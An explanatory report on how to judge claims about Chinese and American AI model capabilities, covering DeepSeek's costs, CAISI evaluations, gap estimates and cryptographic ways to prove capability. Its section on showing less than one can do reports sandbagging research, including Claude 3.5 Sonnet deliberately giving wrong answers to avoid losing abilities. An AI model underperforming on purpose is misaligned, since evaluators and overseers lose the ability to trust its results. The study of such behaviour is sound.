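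Qi Ruifeng, an AI entrepreneur writing on the Chinese news site ifeng.com in December 2026, credits much of China's rapid progress to real gains in the efficiency of its models. But Qi writes that American companies are trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own computing power, data and methods.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

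In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that training it had taken 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many readers took $5.6 million to be the cost of matching the best American models. Investors reasoned that AI companies would need fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. A caption in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the total loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for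 American industry.

DeepSeek's cost figure was probably accurate for the one training run it covered, but investors compared it with everything American companies spent on AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Treating that as the cost of a single model is just as unfair, since a company uses its servers for many projects.

*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, still described DeepSeek's R1 as an "efficient, near-frontier" model more than a year later. Outsiders cannot audit what a model cost to train, but they can measure what it costs to use. In September 2025, American government testers found that one American model did similar work for 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best. By the spring of 2026, they found that DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper than its closest American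 equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's reputation for low cost was therefore better supported in 2026 than in 2025.

### What American testers found

Those testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The first large comparison, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model at its release but was behind the American ones.

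The clearest comparison of a developer's claim with an independent test is CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published that May (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
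|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Fixing real software bugs (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI combined all its results on one scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

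DeepSeek does not seem to have invented its scores, since CAISI got the same result on the science questions. Their findings differed mostly because of the choice of tests, as V4 did worse on some that DeepSeek had left out of its report. Training on public questions might explain part of the gap, but V4 was also well behind on the public hacking challenges. Several public tests were also too easy to show a gap between these models.

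In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai made a similar claim, placing its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. But the model scored 42% on CAISI's private software test, far below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to an American model released six months earlier.

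Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. A week after the announcement, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint test of the model's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tasks attacking a browser component, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. These tests covered only hacking, so they don't refute Moonshot's scores in other fields.

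Z.ai's claims about its next model, GLM-5.3, held up better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. A warning like this also advertises the model. Z.ai's own scores were mixed, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but trailed it at building working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%).

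Japan's AI safety institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

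### How much to trust the testers

CAISI has interests too, so its reports are also displays of American capability. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The center has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards.

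CAISI took steps that make its results more credible. It settled on its benchmarks before it saw how DeepSeek's V4 performed, ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and described its method. It also published findings that did not suit its sponsors, such as V4's lower cost.

The private tests are harder to judge. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes or bias. A Chinese observer who distrusts the Commerce Department has little reason to accept a score on a test that only CAISI can run. Joint tests with Britain help somewhat, although Britain is an American ally.

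### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI models vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in an index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

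Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder tasks and more private tests. Qi writes that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version fell sharply. The best Chinese model on the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with 47 points, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Qi thought the revision reasonable because it gave more weight to long, difficult work.

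Percentages mean little unless the reader knows how hard the tests were. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and 44% behind on the private software test, and a newspaper could accurately report either number.

A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on when companies release their models. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much stronger models in-house. If the American companies hold their models back for three months and the Chinese ones for a week, a seven-month gap between releases means the Chinese companies finished comparable models almost ten months later.

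Computing power offers a rough check on claims about AI capability, because chips are harder to fake than test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But Chinese companies can rent computers abroad, and more efficient methods make up for some of China's shortage.

Some sources of these estimates also have an interest in the result. China Daily has an obvious reason to prefer a small gap between American and Chinese models. American companies may prefer a large gap when they court customers and a small one when they ask for export controls or subsidies. Epoch AI is independent of both governments, but OpenAI paid it to build a mathematics benchmark. Most of the independent tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind, further than their developers' own comparisons suggest.

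### Showing less than one can do

Some developers have reasons to understate what a model can do. A low score may help them avoid regulation, and a state that is ahead may not want to provoke a race or sabotage. Not publishing scores can also make a model seem less capable. Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, although CAISI found it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking. The company may have been hiding this strength or may not have measured it.

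More often, testers miss an ability because they haven't tested the model under the best conditions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests. CAISI also had to test American models with some safeguards turned off to measure their full hacking ability, because a model that refuses a task looks like one that cannot do it.

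A model can also have a dangerous ability despite a low average score. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

A model can also underperform on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects while doing nearly as well as before on others. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the user entered a password. Later that year Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models, told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. In some runs the model then gave wrong answers on purpose.

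Passing a hard, fresh test is better evidence that a model is strong than failing is that it is weak. A weak model almost never passes such a test, but a strong one can fail because of a poor prompt, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Testers can retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities if its weights are public, but they need the developer's help if the model is closed.

### Proving a capability without giving it away

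A developer that reveals a secret capability to get credit for it may help rivals copy or counter it, a tradeoff Green and Long described. But mathematicians and cryptographers have found ways to prove some things while revealing very little.

Mathematical results are the simplest claims to test independently. The developer writes the proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check line by line. An invalid proof fails the check, so observers don't have to trust the developer, although they must confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. The developer reveals the proof but nothing about how it built the model. The check cannot show how much human help the model had.

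An observer can test a developer's claim by setting a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Much of today's encryption, for example, is safe only because nobody can find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. The observer could multiply two large secret primes and send the developer the result. If the developer replied with the two primes, it would prove, without revealing its method, that it could break this kind of encryption.

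A developer can also keep a method secret and prove later that it already had it. It describes the method in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula produces from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or make a different file that matches it. Once the developer releases the file, anyone can confirm that it had the method when it published the hash. The scientist Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published the law of springs as an anagram, which he solved two years later.

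Until then, observers know only that the developer has sealed something, which might be worthless. A developer could also seal 27 guesses and open only the right one, which is the same problem as on Arena. So observers need to know how many files it has sealed.

The most powerful method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets you convince an observer that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a color-blind friend that two identical-looking balls are different colors. The friend hides them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped, and the two of you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right every time is less than one in a million. Your friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is which color.

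Applied to a model, such a proof could work like this.

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. An outside tester then chooses new questions, so the developer cannot train on them.
3. The developer runs the model and publishes its answers with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced them.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such a proof would rule out the trick that users suspected in the Reflection affair, but it would not reveal whether a model had deliberately underperformed. It is also impractical for the largest models at present, because producing it takes far more computing than running the model.

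The method already works for narrower claims. In March 2026, Google researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break a widely used form of encryption with much less hardware than experts had thought. They kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it.

If none of these methods fits, a developer can show the evidence to someone the observers trust. The value of that person's word depends on their competence and on what they would lose by lying, as it does when someone recommends a job applicant. Developers can also publicly commit in advance to testing and evaluating their models, as CSET suggests, which would make a later refusal embarrassing.

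### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

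By itself, Anthropic and OpenAI's claim that their models had found encryption flaws was weak evidence, because both companies benefit when people think their models are powerful and nobody could check the claim from what they published. But they had told the American government first. On December 2, the National Security Agency, which employs many cryptographers, and two other federal bodies had announced that American companies had disclosed such discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

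Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The agency had learned of the discovery from the United States, so its confirmation is strongest if its own experts worked through the mathematics.

The same confirmation can persuade some observers more than others. Suppose an observer thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, and that the British agency would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. The agency's confirmation would raise the observer's estimate to 98%. An official in Beijing might accept the first two figures but think Britain would back a false American claim half the time. The confirmation would then raise the official's estimate to only 81%.

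The companies also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving takes money and effort, so the commitment is some evidence that they believe what they say. That evidence is weakened because the threat from quantum computers already gave them a reason to switch.

The announcement left open how serious the weaknesses are, which matters more to a rival than whether the claim is true. They might slightly reduce a safety margin, or they might let somebody with enough computers read secret messages. The three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*,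 read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent. Bitcoin, which depends on one of the older kinds of cryptography, rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 and then lost the gain the same day, according to The Rupture Brief.

Rivals now know, even from this cautious statement, that there are weaknesses to find and that AI models found them. By saying that the newer standards rest on different mathematics, the companies also implied that the weaknesses are in the older methods those standards replace. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so a third probably could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy may therefore do no more than give others time to change their systems.

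The companies could have proved more by answering a challenge, which would have shown how serious the weaknesses were but also revealed which algorithm was affected. A cryptographic hash of the withheld methods would have revealed almost nothing and let each company prove later what it knew on December 5, but their statement did not include one. The weaknesses probably would not have undermined such a hash, because one of the NIST standards that the companies called unaffected relies on the same kind of hash function.

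Foreign governments can't tell from the announcement whether the United States can now read some of their messages. Moving to the new standards is sensible even for a government that thinks the two companies are exaggerating, because replacing old cryptography sooner than necessary is less harmful than risking its secrets.
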